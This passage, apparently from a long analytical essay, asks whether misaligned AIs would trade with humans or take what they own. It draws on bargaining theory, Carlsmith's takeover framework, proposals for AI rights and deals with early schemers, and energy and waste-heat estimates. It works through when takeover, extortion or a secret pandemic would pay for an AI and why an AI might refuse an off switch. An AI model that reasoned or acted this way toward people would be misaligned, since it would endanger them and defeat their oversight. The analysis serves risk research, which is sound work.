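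Those customers still need money. If people own the AI companies, they can spend their profits on live music and restaurants, and musicians and waiters can earn a living. If misaligned AIs own most of the wealth, they may not want either. Demand for human work could also survive but shrink, as it did for horses, which people still keep for pleasure but in far smaller numbers than they once kept for work.

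Ownership is therefore the most important of these replies. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, because people also have income from investments and other sources. Barnett's analysis for Epoch AI also lists government welfare and charity. Korinek and Stiglitz add that taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it, so governments could use part of the landowners' gains to compensate workers and leave everyone better off. For anyone without property, being better off depends on governments doing this.

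Most of these models assume that people own the AIs. Korinek and Stiglitz also consider AIs that nobody owns and that use resources for their own ends, which is closer to the argument about misaligned AI. At first, people would gain a lot from trading with them, because the AIs would mostly want things such as silicon that people have little direct use for. As the AIs multiplied, they would bid up the price of land and energy until ordinary people couldn't afford them. The human population might shrink without a famine, because more people would decide they couldn't afford children.

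Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a human "reservation", in which the law would stop people from selling their land and other scarce resources to AIs. People start out owning these resources, and under such a law they could keep using them whatever the market price. Without it, they would be tempted to sell, because AIs might be more patient and would offer more than any human buyer. Even if every sale were voluntary and satisfied both sides, people could end up with too little to live on.

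A reservation also needs someone to enforce it. Korinek and Stiglitz compare people facing a far more intelligent AI to a two-year-old trying to assert property rights against adults. *AGI & War* adds that property is easier to steal than labour, so people who live off property make more tempting targets than those who live off their work.

### Trading with ants

A common objection to the idea that powerful AIs would trade with us is that we don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this objection mistakes the reason we don't. Ants could do many things that people would pay for, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or leaving the kitchen, and people can't get most of these services by force.

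Ants would also be cheap to hire. A million of them eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 in sugar, so Grace guesses they might work for $5. A human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Judging by how fast meat ants strip a carcass, a colony could carry off about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria. People don't hire ants, because they can't explain the job to them and because an ant may not be able to remember a promise for five minutes.

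Grace is right that the communication barrier wouldn't apply to AI, which can already talk to people. Reliability could still be a barrier. People can keep agreements, but a deal with humanity would have to hold for billions of them. They would also need to be able to rely on the AI, and its ability to talk doesn't show that they could.

The part about wages doesn't carry over. Grace's ants are worth hiring because feeding them costs much less than getting the work done any other way. In the energy example, feeding the person costs ten times as much as using the AI. Horses are a closer comparison. People could direct and rely on them well enough to work with them for thousands of years, but still replaced them once engines were cheaper. Grace accepts that people may at some point be less useful to AIs than ants could be to us, but notes that this needn't happen as soon as AIs become powerful.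 People might keep some niche uses for a while.

Even if people had no useful skills, staying out of an AI's way would still be a valuable service. Grace imagines offering ants a plate of honey in the garden if they leave the house. An AI might make people a similar offer, worth up to the resources it would otherwise use to remove them. But Grace also counts it as a gain from trade if the ants leave only so that we don't kill them. They are then better off than if they had stayed and died, but worse off than if nobody had wanted the house.

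## Bargaining theory: when force pays better than agreement

An AI strong enough to take what people own doesn't have to trade with them. Whether it uses force depends on how force compares with the best deal it can get.

In April 2024, in comments on the forum page for Dung's paper, Barnett argued that an AI would usually be better off making a deal than trying to take over the world, because the attempt is risky and destroys much of what the winner hoped to gain. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, would normally do better to compromise, earn money lawfully and buy them.

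This argument could apply even if a takeover would be easy, because an AI might still gain less from it than from getting rich within the law. As an AI grows stronger, a takeover becomes easier but may also become less worthwhile. Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, compares future humans with today's hunter-gatherers, who hardly ever get in the way of anyone else's plans. Hunter-gatherers don't run the world's major governments, but if they did, other people would have a reason to fight them.

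Barnett also thinks the usual argument for AI takeover would wrongly predict takeovers among humans. People don't share one another's goals either, and one could pick out a group who together own more than 99% of the world's wealth and could dispossess everyone else if they united. Such a group doesn't dispossess the rest, largely because its members aren't coordinated. Barnett adds that social scientists usually explain peace between strong and weak groups by the cost of war, not by moral restraint.

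Dung replied that an agent would probably try to take control if it was unified, powerful enough and completely indifferent to other people's freedom and welfare. If the agent lacked either unity or complete indifference, Dung found the outcome hard to predict. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, doubted that the theory of war deserved so much trust, since researchers still disagree about why wars happen. Dai also suggested that concern for others explains part of today's peace. Barnett answered that people presumably felt such concern in 1500 too, when war was more common.

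The comparison with today's world is also weak because it depends on the value of human labor. Garett Jones had pointed out that the powerful now prefer trading with the powerless to destroying them. *AGI and war* responds that most of the value of production now goes to human workers, so a war destroys the most valuable thing there is to win. If machines did nearly all the work, an attacker could kill the people and keep almost everything of value.

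### The range of deals that both sides prefer to war

Barnett relies on a model that the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995. The philosopher Goldstein applies it to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over resources worth 100. If they fight, the AI has a 0.6 chance of winning everything, and fighting costs each side 10.

- The AI expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from war.
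- Humans expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30.

Any split that gives the AI between 50 and 70 is therefore better for both sides than war. These splits make up the bargaining range, which is 20 wide because the two sides would together lose 20 by fighting.

The calculation assumes only that each side wants more of the pot, not that either cares about the other, which is why Barnett can say that misalignment alone doesn't lead to war. Fearon's model helps explain why wars still happen. The two sides may disagree about who would win, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal. Goldstein argues that both problems are especially likely between humans and AI.

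### Disagreement about who would win

In an example from Wei Dai, an AI thinks it has a 99% chance of winning a war, while humans think they have a 50% chance. With the pot and costs above, the AI would refuse anything less than 89 and humans anything less than 40. These demands add up to 129, so no division of the pot satisfies both.

Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreements. Nobody knows how to convert an AI's test scores into its chance of winning a war. There has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from, and weapons that kill people may do nothing to software. Even an AI's makers often can't predict how it will behave in a new situation.

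Uncertainty alone wouldn't prevent a deal, because both sides might still agree on the odds. But they may interpret the evidence differently, and each has a reason to bluff. Goldstein also expects many people to be overconfident. Someone who thinks an AI can never be more than an obedient tool will put humanity's chance of victory at 100% and see no need to bargain.

Barnett accepted that human irrationality could cause a war with AI, but pointed out that irrational humans are already mostly at peace with one another. It isn't obvious why replacing one irrational side with a rational one would make things worse. In a later comment on Dung's paper, Wei Dai answered that people can judge their chances against other people from a long record of wars, but their beliefs about a war with AI could be wildly wrong.

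### Deals that a growing power can't promise to keep

A deal can also fail when both sides agree on the odds. In a commitment problem, a deal would benefit both sides, but at least one side can't credibly promise to keep it later. Goldstein thinks growing AI capabilities would create this problem, because an AI that accepts a fair share now may be able to demand much more later.

Suppose a new pot of 100 appears in each of ten periods. The two sides can fight only once, and the winner keeps that period's pot and all later ones. The AI's chance of winning is 0.6 in the first period and 0.9 in every later period. Fighting still costs each side 10.

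If humans fight immediately, they expect 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390. If they wait, they can get at most the whole pot of 100 in the first period. After that, a war would bring them only 0.1 × 900 − 10 = 80, so an AI that sets the terms has no reason to offer more, and waiting gives humans at most 180. Even if they bargained for everything saved by avoiding a later war, they would get only 200.

A deal that gave humans 40 in every period would be better for both sides than fighting. Humans would receive 400 instead of 390, and the AI 600 instead of 590. But after the first period the AI could break the deal and demand nearly everything. Humans know this in advance, so they do better to fight while they still have a reasonable chance.

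*Inefficient Peace or Preventive War? (2021)* reaches the same conclusion for two states, one rising and one declining. The declining state attacks unless its cost of war is high enough to deter it. In the example above, where fighting costs humans 10, they would wait only if it cost them at least 300.

The speed of the change matters too. Suppose the AI's chance of winning still rises from 0.6 to 0.9, but in nine equal steps. The AI can then avoid war by offering humans just enough each period that fighting would be no better for them.

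| Period | AI's chance of winning | Humans' share of that period's pot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 70 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 63 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 43 |
| 9 | 0.87 | 17 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0 |

Humans receive a total of 390 over the ten periods, exactly what they would expect from fighting at the start. They are never attacked, but they have nothing left by the end. Slower growth in AI's power can therefore prevent a war without stopping humans from losing what they have.

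Goldstein worries that the change would be sudden. AI systems tend to improve as developers use more data and computing power, but some abilities have appeared abruptly. AI systems that improve other AI systems could also speed up progress. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor as a case of a state using force to stop a rival from gaining power.

Some deals would themselves change the balance of power. An AI would be weaker in every later dispute if it let people install an off switch, and people would be weaker if they let the AI improve itself. Even a compromise that allowed only a little self-improvement would shift some power to the AI.

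Wei Dai raised this problem in reply to Barnett, asking how people could know that an AI wouldn't take what they owned once it was stronger. Dai expected that people who agreed to peace without credible assurances would soon lose what they had, either gradually through scams, blackmail and theft, or all at once.

### Limits on war, and Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein's remaining concern is how far a war would escalate once it began. Suppose each side can fight a limited war or a total one. If both fight a limited war, each gets 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side then does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

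The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems with focal points, options that stand out so clearly that each side expects the other to choose them. When people can win a prize by all naming the same positive number without talking, they tend to choose 1. Armies may stop at a coastline or avoid using nuclear weapons for a similar reason.

Many of these limits depend on the two sides being alike. Each army spares the other's civilians partly because it has civilians of its own to protect. An AI may have no civilians, cities or territory, and its data centres may be inside human cities. However, if both sides foresee that a war would be more destructive, they have more to gain from avoiding one. The lack of focal points for limiting a war could therefore make war less likely, but more destructive if it happened.

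Goldstein proposes remedies for each of these problems:

- **Disagreement about the odds:** Measure the capabilities that matter in war more accurately, run war games, learn more about how AI systems work inside, and design systems that weigh evidence as people do.
- **Changes in power:** Limit how fast AI capabilities grow, and restrict the use of AI to improve AI.
- **Missing focal points:** Separate civilian from military AI systems, and perhaps give AIs a territory of their own, such as Antarctica.
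- **Too little to lose from war:** Give AIs property and contract rights so that they can trade, and let them take part in democratic politics, since democracies seldom fight one another.

Some of these remedies could work against others. Territory and property might give AIs more reason to keep the peace, but would also make them stronger. Goldstein aims to prevent war, and a policy that does so may still reduce humanity's relative influence.

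Goldstein also limits the analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. Much weaker systems pose little threat, and much stronger ones face no difficult strategic choice, just as people have no reason to bargain with an anthill they are about to step on.

### What peace leaves the weaker side

The bargaining range still exists when one side is much stronger, but it may offer the weaker side almost nothing. Suppose the AI is certain to win the pot of 100 and would lose only 0.1 by fighting. It expects 99.9 from war, so it will reject any deal that leaves humans more than 0.1.

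Both sides still prefer this deal to war, so the model predicts peace, but it doesn't predict that humans will keep power. In general, the most humans can get is their chance of winning multiplied by the value of the pot, plus the value of the losses the AI would suffer from fighting. If humans have no chance of winning, they can get at most the value of those losses. As with wages, this limit doesn't depend on what people need to live.

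Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a similar objection in the comments on Barnett's essay. Suppose an AI offers not to release a deadly virus if people pay it enough to double its wealth. Both sides prefer this to a pandemic, but it is extortion, and another AI could demand a larger ransom five minutes later. Byrnes added that if AIs lost almost nothing by going to war, and people had almost nothing to offer, the "deal" might be a painless death for anyone who didn't resist.

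Barnett replied that such extortion was possible but wouldn't leave people worse off than if AIs had never existed. AIs would produce so much that people could still expect something like a comfortable retirement.

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) builds a model that can test Barnett's claim. Mohseni points out that bargaining theory compares a deal with what each side would get if talks failed, while Barnett compares it with life before AI. If an AI can make people much worse off when talks fail, they may accept a deal that leaves them worse off than they were before AI.

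In Mohseni's model, AI makes resources more productive in human hands. If each unit becomes ten times as productive, people need only a tenth of all resources to live as well as before. An AI that doesn't care about them might let them have this much for either of two reasons:

- **It needs their help.** Suppose people's work and institutions can keep going on a tenth of resources or less. A deal can then leave both sides better off than they would be without each other only if the AI, working alone with all the resources, would produce less than 90% of what the same resources would yield with human help.
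- **They can do it enough damage.** If the AI doesn't need people at all, it will accept a deal that gives them a tenth of resources only if fighting them would cost it more than a tenth of what it could produce.

These conditions show only that such a deal is possible. A stronger bargainer could still push people down to a smaller share.

If fighting would cost the AI only 0.1% of its potential output, resources would have to become more than 1,000 times as productive in human hands for Barnett's claim to hold. Such an increase is easier to imagine for computing than for farmland. Barnett could still be right if AI brought enormous growth and people needed few of the things that remained scarce.

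Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that people's ability to help or harm an AI would become relatively less important as the AI grew more capable. In that case, people would stay as well off as before only if the AI cared enough about them. Mohseni's comparison covers how well people live, not their relative influence.

### How an AI would compare takeover with its alternatives

Fearon's model reduces the choice to a pot, a chance of winning and a cost. Carlsmith's 2024 essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* adds more detail about what the AI wants. To choose takeover rationally, an AI must be able to plan and carry out plans, care about outcomes in the world, and care about them over a long enough period for a takeover to pay off. It must also prefer the attempt to its "best benign alternative", meaning the best it could do without taking over. Five things affect this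 comparison:

- How much the AI values its best benign alternative.
- How much it values the world it could create after taking over.
- How much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
- How likely the attempt is to succeed.
- How bad a failed attempt would be for the AI.

For example, suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, a failed one is worth nothing, and its best benign alternative is worth 40. It will attempt a takeover if its chance of success is above 40%. If failure is worth −100, because people would delete the AI, the chance must be above 70%. If the AI also dislikes lying and killing so much that success is worth only 70 to it, the chance must be above 82%.

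An AI that is almost certain to succeed is much harder to deter. With a 99% chance of success, the prospect of deletion lowers the value of an attempt only from 99 to 98. If the AI also has many ways to take over, it may be able to avoid the ones it dislikes. Carlsmith thinks the situation is "extremely scary" if AIs become this powerful. But if an AI could take over only by hacking data centres or lying to people, a dislike of these things might be enough to stop it, even if that dislike was only roughly trained into it.

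Barnett replied that a takeover could be easy and still not be worth the trouble. An AI might calculate that taking over would leave it with one paperclip fewer than working within the law. Another reader answered that Carlsmith's framework already accounted for such losses, and that people should also fear nonviolent, legal takeovers. AIs might, for example, persuade politicians to legalise heat pollution and then build so many factories that the oceans boiled. Barnett counted this as violence, but granted that his argument didn't cover a case where people voluntarily handed over control. He regards a lawful and peaceful transfer of wealth and power to AIs as much less bad than a violent one.

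A more pessimistic reader expected an AI with no human values to see almost no value in its best benign alternative to takeover. If that alternative and a failed takeover were both worth nothing to the AI, any chance of success would be a reason to try. Barnett's argument therefore depends on AIs being able to spend lawfully earned wealth on something they value.

Replying to Thorstad and other critics of the 2021 report, Carlsmith pointed out that the report did discuss how to control an AI's incentives, but agreed that its treatment of instrumental convergence was one of its weakest parts. Carlsmith now sees no "very clean argument" for expecting dangerous power-seeking from AIs that can't take over easily, only a list of problems that become more worrying as takeover becomes easier.

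### Legal rights for AI systems

If an AI compares takeover with its best alternative, people could make the AI safer by improving that alternative. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, proposes giving AIs legal rights for the sake of human safety rather than AI welfare. These include rights to own property and make contracts.

An AI without legal rights may have little to lose by rebelling. With rights, it could expect to gain from trade for years, and an attack would put those gains at risk. Suppose trade with people is worth 5 to an AI in each of ten periods, and an attack would bring it a net gain of 30. It does better by trading, which brings it 50. But if it learns to make most of what it buys from people, and trade is then worth only 2 per period, trading brings it 20 and it does better by attacking.

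Salib and Goldstein accept this limit. In a passage Mohseni quotes, they set aside the most capable AIs, which might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. When a reader of their forum post asked whether AIs with property rights would soon own everything, the reply was that much depends on whether people keep an absolute or comparative advantage in producing something. But comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee people a wage they can live on.

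Barnett supports legal rights for AIs because strict control gives them a reason to hide their goals. A paperclip-loving AI with roughly human abilities would risk deactivation if it stole or used violence, but if it could own property, it could buy paperclips openly. Barnett would combine such rights with some controls and would not grant AIs every right they asked for.

Byrnes objected that rights would only move the line between what AIs may and may not do. An AI that could own property might get even more paperclips by also secretly starting a pandemic. In Byrnes's example, killing its human business partners would double the AI's wealth, but it would have a 40% chance of getting caught. Even if it lost everything when caught, it could expect 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth. People could not bargain with it beforehand either, because it would have to reveal its plan to bargain.

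Barnett answered that starting a pandemic would be a bad idea for AIs in the near term, because it would disrupt the economy and survivors would retaliate. Later, AIs might want rules that protect weaker agents, because each AI would expect newer systems to overtake it.

Byrnes doubted that such rules would hold. Most people care about fitting in with their society's norms, so they help to punish the few who don't. If nearly all AIs obeyed rules only when doing so benefited them, the AIs enforcing the rules would be no more reliable than the rest. A large enough group could also agree to change the rules and divide people's property among themselves. Barnett thinks people largely learned to respect property and contracts because these arrangements worked, so AIs facing similar problems could learn to do the same. But this reply holds only as long as respecting human property benefits the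 AIs.

*How to Count AIs (2026)* considers the related worry that an AI running a corporation might behave well while it gathered resources, then turn against people once it was strong enough. The paper answers that misaligned AIs would seek resources anyway, and that corporations would make this visible to courts, which could confiscate the corporations' assets or dissolve them. This visibility is an advantage while courts can enforce their orders, but once an AI can defy the courts, its visible assets are no easier to take than hidden ones.

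In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that control will fail in the long run for much the same reason. Threatening to destroy an AI unless it adopts human values can work only if the AI wants to survive and people never lose their advantage over it. Sekatskaya expects people to lose that advantage and proposes a social contract that benefits both sides. But a contract needs something to make the stronger side comply, so losing the advantage would be a problem for this proposal too.

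### Paying early systems to cooperate

A more limited proposal is to make deals while AIs are still too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying misaligned AIs to reveal that they are misaligned and to help people guard against more dangerous systems built later. An early system may have few better options, because its chance of taking over is small and its successors may not share its goals.

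Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of gaining 100 by taking over, and failure costs it nothing. It would accept a certain payment of anything above 10. If it thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will pay, they must promise more than 20. An AI with a 95% chance of success and the same doubts would want more than 190, which is more than there is to give. (An AI that disliked risk would accept less, as Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* points out.)

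Here the commitment problem is on the human side, because people can promise to reward an AI for its help and then switch it off instead. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains that the AI also has trouble checking whether an offer is real, because people control much of what it can observe. They could stage a fake offer to see how the AI responds.

Several proposals try to make human promises more believable. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* aims to let AIs trust a company when it makes an honest offer. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (2025) describes a legal arrangement in which a foundation would represent an AI's interests in deals with its developer. A human-run institution would therefore back the promise even if the AI had no legal rights, though the AI would have to trust the foundation's trustees.

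*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends prioritizing deals that both sides can complete and check soon, because these require less trust. In the ten-period example, humans couldn't rely on a promise that covered all ten periods, but an exchange completed within the first period would not depend on what the AI did later. Such deals could still have lasting benefits, for example if an AI revealed a flaw in how developers were training its successors.

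Alexa Pan, who studies deals with AIs at Redwood Research, told Transformer for *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs needn't have inner experiences for such deals to work, as long as they respond to incentives. But the AIs people most need to deal with have the least reason to agree. A co-author's summary of *Making deals with early schemers* says that AIs powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't want this kind of deal. Early deals would therefore have to help people prevent later AIs from becoming that powerful, or make sure that those AIs cared about people.

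## Physical estimates: whether matter and energy are scarce enough to fight over

What people own is worth less to an AI that can easily get the same things elsewhere. Standard physical figures show how much energy and matter there is beyond what people own.

### Human needs in watts

A watt is one joule of energy per second. The Sun gives off 3.828 × 10^26 watts, according to the standard value recommended by the International Astronomical Union (2015).

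Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,378 kilometres, and each square metre of the disc receives 1,361 watts. The total is 1.74 × 10^17 watts, or 4.54 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky uses the same fraction, and the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant* gives almost the same one.

People use far less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) reports that the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules (600 × 10^18 joules) in 2025, an average of about 1.9 × 10^13 watts. This covers electricity, heating, transport and industry, but not food. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts (8 × 10^11 watts) from food.

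| Total | Watts | Share that eight billion bodies need | Share that equals today's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| World energy supply, 2025 | 1.9 × 10^13 | 1 in 24 | All of it |
| Sunlight reaching Earth | 1.74 × 10^17 | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 9,200 |
| The Sun's output | 3.83 × 10^26 | 1 in 480 trillion | 1 in 20 trillion |

The figure for bodies is a minimum. Crops store only a small part of the sunlight that falls on them, so feeding people takes much more sunlight than their bodies use. If it took a thousand times as much, people would need about one part in 220 of the sunlight reaching Earth, but only about one part in 480 billion of the Sun's output.

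Matter is also far more plentiful elsewhere. By the IAU's figures, Jupiter has about 318 times Earth's mass and the Sun about 333,000 times.

### A small share of a large fortune

Some people conclude from figures like these that even AIs with no concern for humans would leave Earth alone, because space has so much more matter and energy. This is the abundance argument. In a follow-up Q&A, a host of the podcast *Bankless* asked Yudkowsky why an AI couldn't just leave Earth for somewhere more interesting. In his essay on the subject, Yudkowsky attributes the argument to "e/accs", or effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster.

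Yudkowsky replies that AIs wouldn't necessarily leave Earth its sunlight just because they could easily spare it. If they surrounded the Sun with a Dyson shell, a vast structure that captures all its light, leaving a hole for Earth's share would mean giving up 4.5 × 10^-10 of that light. The same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion, is about $77. Arnault could easily spare that much, but he wouldn't necessarily give it away.

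Nate Soares, who wrote a book on AI risk with Yudkowsky, similarly argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI can take both the energy in the Sun and the energy in living things on Earth, without having to choose between them.

The reply shows that even a small loss counts against leaving Earth's energy alone. If an AI can always do a little better with more energy, which is an assumption about its goals, it gains by taking Earth's share, however much it already has elsewhere.

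But the reply also assumes that the AI has no concern for humans. Yudkowsky makes this explicit by saying that whether Arnault spends $77 on something depends almost entirely on whether Arnault wants to. Yudkowsky adds that if an AI did want people to live, 800 gigawatts would keep their bodies going, so a smaller Solar System would be enough.

However, the size of the Solar System does matter if an AI cares about people only slightly. An AI that would give up a millionth of its income to keep people alive would give up the equivalent of $77 out of $170 billion, but not a tenth of its income. The larger its income, the smaller the share it would have to give up, so the less it would have to care about people. On the same scale, 800 gigawatts would cost Arnault about a thirtieth of a cent.

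The comparison also treats sunlight as a gift to people, although they already have it. That wouldn't matter to an AI that cared only about energy, but it could matter to one even slightly reluctant to take what others have.

### How little concern might be enough

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Soares's post that even a tiny preference for human survival would outweigh what an AI could gain by killing humans. Christiano guessed that killing them would increase the AI's resources by between a trillionth and a billionth. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend much more than that on many goals, such as respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

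Slight hostility would be just as decisive, because an AI that mildly disliked people, or particularly wanted to turn Earth into a data centre, would also need few resources to act on that preference. Christiano considers such preferences a more likely cause of human deaths than pure indifference, and has put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at roughly 50%.

A small gain from trade might also be enough for AIs to leave people their sunlight. To pay for it, people would have to offer something worth one part in 2.2 billion of the AIs' income. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault an Oreo for $77. Even if Arnault valued an Oreo that highly, he would buy one for less from someone else.

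This is a good objection for anything AIs could make for themselves, and human workers face the same problem over wages. It is weaker for things only people can supply. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, mentioned that humanity might be valuable for science and that an AI might be unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed its makers. Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save records of human brains to sell to aliens, but he would still count that as death for those people.

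Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the point about slight concern in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an AI with billions of preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". It might devote a billionth of the universe's resources to this, which would be plenty, since a billionth of the Sun's output is more than twice the sunlight Earth receives.

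They object that the AI would have to care in exactly the right way. It might grant every wish, including the first one anyone makes for humanity to be destroyed. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. Its other preferences could also interfere. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve people might likewise change them to suit its own tastes.

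This is a strong objection to the hope that a slightly caring AI would give people a wonderful future. It is weaker against the hope that the AI would leave Earth roughly as it is, because doing so doesn't require the AI to work out what people want. But the AI would still need to prefer real people to some substitute, and Soares expects that an AI slightly fond of "something kinda like humans" would build the substitute.

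### How growth removes the surplus

The comparison with Arnault assumes that AIs already control the Sun's whole output. They would first have to grow to that scale, probably starting on Earth.

Starting from about 2 × 10^13 watts, energy use would have to double 13 times to equal all the sunlight that falls on Earth, and 44 times to equal the Sun's whole output. At the 1.7% growth the Energy Institute reports for 2025, each doubling takes about 41 years.

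AI could make growth much faster. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how quickly a fully automated economy could reproduce itself. With robots and AIs doing all the work but no other new technology, the economy could double every 9 to 14 months. The estimate includes construction delays and the rising cost of mining and energy. If people consumed part of the output instead of reinvesting it, doubling would take 1.2 to 2.2 years. Energy use would grow at about the same pace as the economy, because production methods would stay as they are today.

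Heat would become a problem before energy ran out. Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) estimate the resulting warming with this formula:

ΔT / T₀ = (1 + 4Q / ((1 − A) × S))^(1/4) − 1

ΔT is the warming, and T₀ is Earth's average surface temperature of 288 kelvin, or about 15 °C. Q is the waste heat per square metre of Earth's surface, S is the 1,361 watts of sunlight per square metre, and A is the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3. The exponent is 1/4 because a warm body radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature.

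Q is now only about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the warming effect of greenhouse gases people have added, but Q grows with energy use. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that a rapid warming of 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and that 12 °C could make large areas uninhabitable for humans. At about 42 °C, Earth could begin to lose its water. Putting these temperatures into their formula gives the first three rows below.

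| Level of energy use | Watts | Doublings from today | Years at 1.7% growth | Years at one doubling a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth by 6 °C | 1.0 × 10^16 | 9 | 370 | 9 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 12 °C | 2.2 × 10^16 | 10 | 410 | 10 |
| Waste heat warms Earth by 42 °C | 8.8 × 10^16 | 12 | 500 | 12 |
| All the sunlight that falls on Earth | 1.7 × 10^17 | 13 | 540 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^26 | 44 | 1,800 | 44 |

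The warming figures assume that the energy comes from sources such as nuclear power and is used on Earth. They are also for the final temperature, which would take time to reach because the oceans warm slowly. Even so, an economy that doubled every year would release dangerous amounts of heat within about a decade, while still using only a small part of the energy that Earth receives.

Balbi and Lingam show that solar power can add heat to the planet, because panels are usually darker than the ground they cover and absorb light that Earth would have reflected. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, are therefore only partly right to consider solar power safe in this respect on the grounds that it redirects heat that would have arrived anyway. Covering the whole planet with perfectly absorbing panels would leave no sunlight for crops and, by Balbi and Lingam's formula,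 would warm the planet by about 27 °C.

Greater efficiency would delay scarcity for a while. Zhu and Zhu expect AI to save more energy than it uses at first, for example by finding better routes for the more than 40,000 large ships at sea. But they also expect that an AI-run economy could later grow enough to use more energy than AI had saved. If machines did ten times as much with each joule, an economy that kept doubling would reach each row of the table only a little over three doublings later.

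The DSHR blog (2026) quotes Nachtrieb and Smith, who call this constraint on data centres the "Kelvin Limit". It would apply even if data centres had an infinite source of energy.

### Why Earth's resources would come first

An AI would probably start with Earth, because it would need the mines, power stations and chip factories here to build its first equipment in space. Metals would hardly slow it. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that poorer ores would lower the economy's growth rate only from 0.79 a year to about 0.77. Fossil fuels are a greater constraint, because the construction needed to quadruple the economy would use up most of the remaining oil. Running on nuclear power would lower the growth rate to about 0.50, and solar power with batteries to about 0.45.

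An AI in a hurry might also want the energy stored in living things. Soares recalls, without having checked the calculation recently, that burning everything alive on a square metre of Earth gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight there. Even if this were true of the whole surface, burning all life on Earth would yield less energy than the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second, so the fuel would be almost worthless to an AI that controlled the Sun. But it could equal decades of humanity's present energy use, which would make it valuable to an AI confined to Earth.

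Soares thinks even a small gain in speed could be worth having, because the universe's expansion is carrying galaxies permanently out of reach. Christiano doubts that sparing people would slow an AI much. He guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay it by about a month rather than a year. He also finds it much more plausible that the by-products of rapid industrialisation would ruin Earth's climate than that a Dyson shell would block its sunlight. The table supports this view, since waste heat warms Earth by 12 °C about 34 doublings before anyone uses the Sun's whole output.

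A month's delay could matter more to AIs that are competing with one another. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is a conflict in which AIs must grow fast or seize resources to win. A delay would matter more the faster economies grow. An economy a month ahead of an otherwise identical rival is only 6% larger if both double every year, but twice as large if both double every month.

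Restraint can similarly put a country at a disadvantage. In an example from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, two countries start out equal, but one reinvests everything it produces and the other only half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. The author told Forethought that competition makes this kind of restraint unstable.

As an AI grew, it could therefore leave Earth's sunlight untouched by giving up a smaller share of its energy. An AI that had only the sunlight falling on Earth would have to give up all of it, while one with the Sun's whole output would have to give up one part in 2.2 billion. Slight concern for people might protect them in the second case but not in the first, so the abundance argument is weakest while an AI is still confined to Earth. But an early AI might have other reasons to spare people, such as needing their help or fearing their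 resistance.

An AI could have several reasons to leave Earth. Space offers far more sunlight, and machines don't need air or farmland. People could also make Earth less attractive by taxing waste heat or restricting the land AIs may use, as long as they could enforce the rules.

Heat gives an AI reasons both to leave Earth and to stay. Zhu and Zhu suggest moving data centres into space to keep their waste heat away from living things. But equipment in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it, so a cluster that gave off gigawatts of heat would need cooling fins covering several square kilometres. Each rocket launch also releases heat on Earth, and the data centre would have to run in orbit long enough to offset it. An AI that didn't care about living things would have no reason to move until the heat interfered with its own machines, which might be long after the heat had become deadly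 to people.

Even AIs that had moved to space could overheat Earth. If a Dyson shell inside Earth's orbit gave off its waste heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about as much energy from it as it now receives from the Sun. If the shell also had a hole that let normal sunlight reach Earth, the total would double, and Balbi and Lingam's formula gives a warming of more than 50 °C. Sparing Earth would therefore cost more than the equivalent of $77, because the AIs would also have to direct their waste heat away from it.

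### Data centres and household electricity

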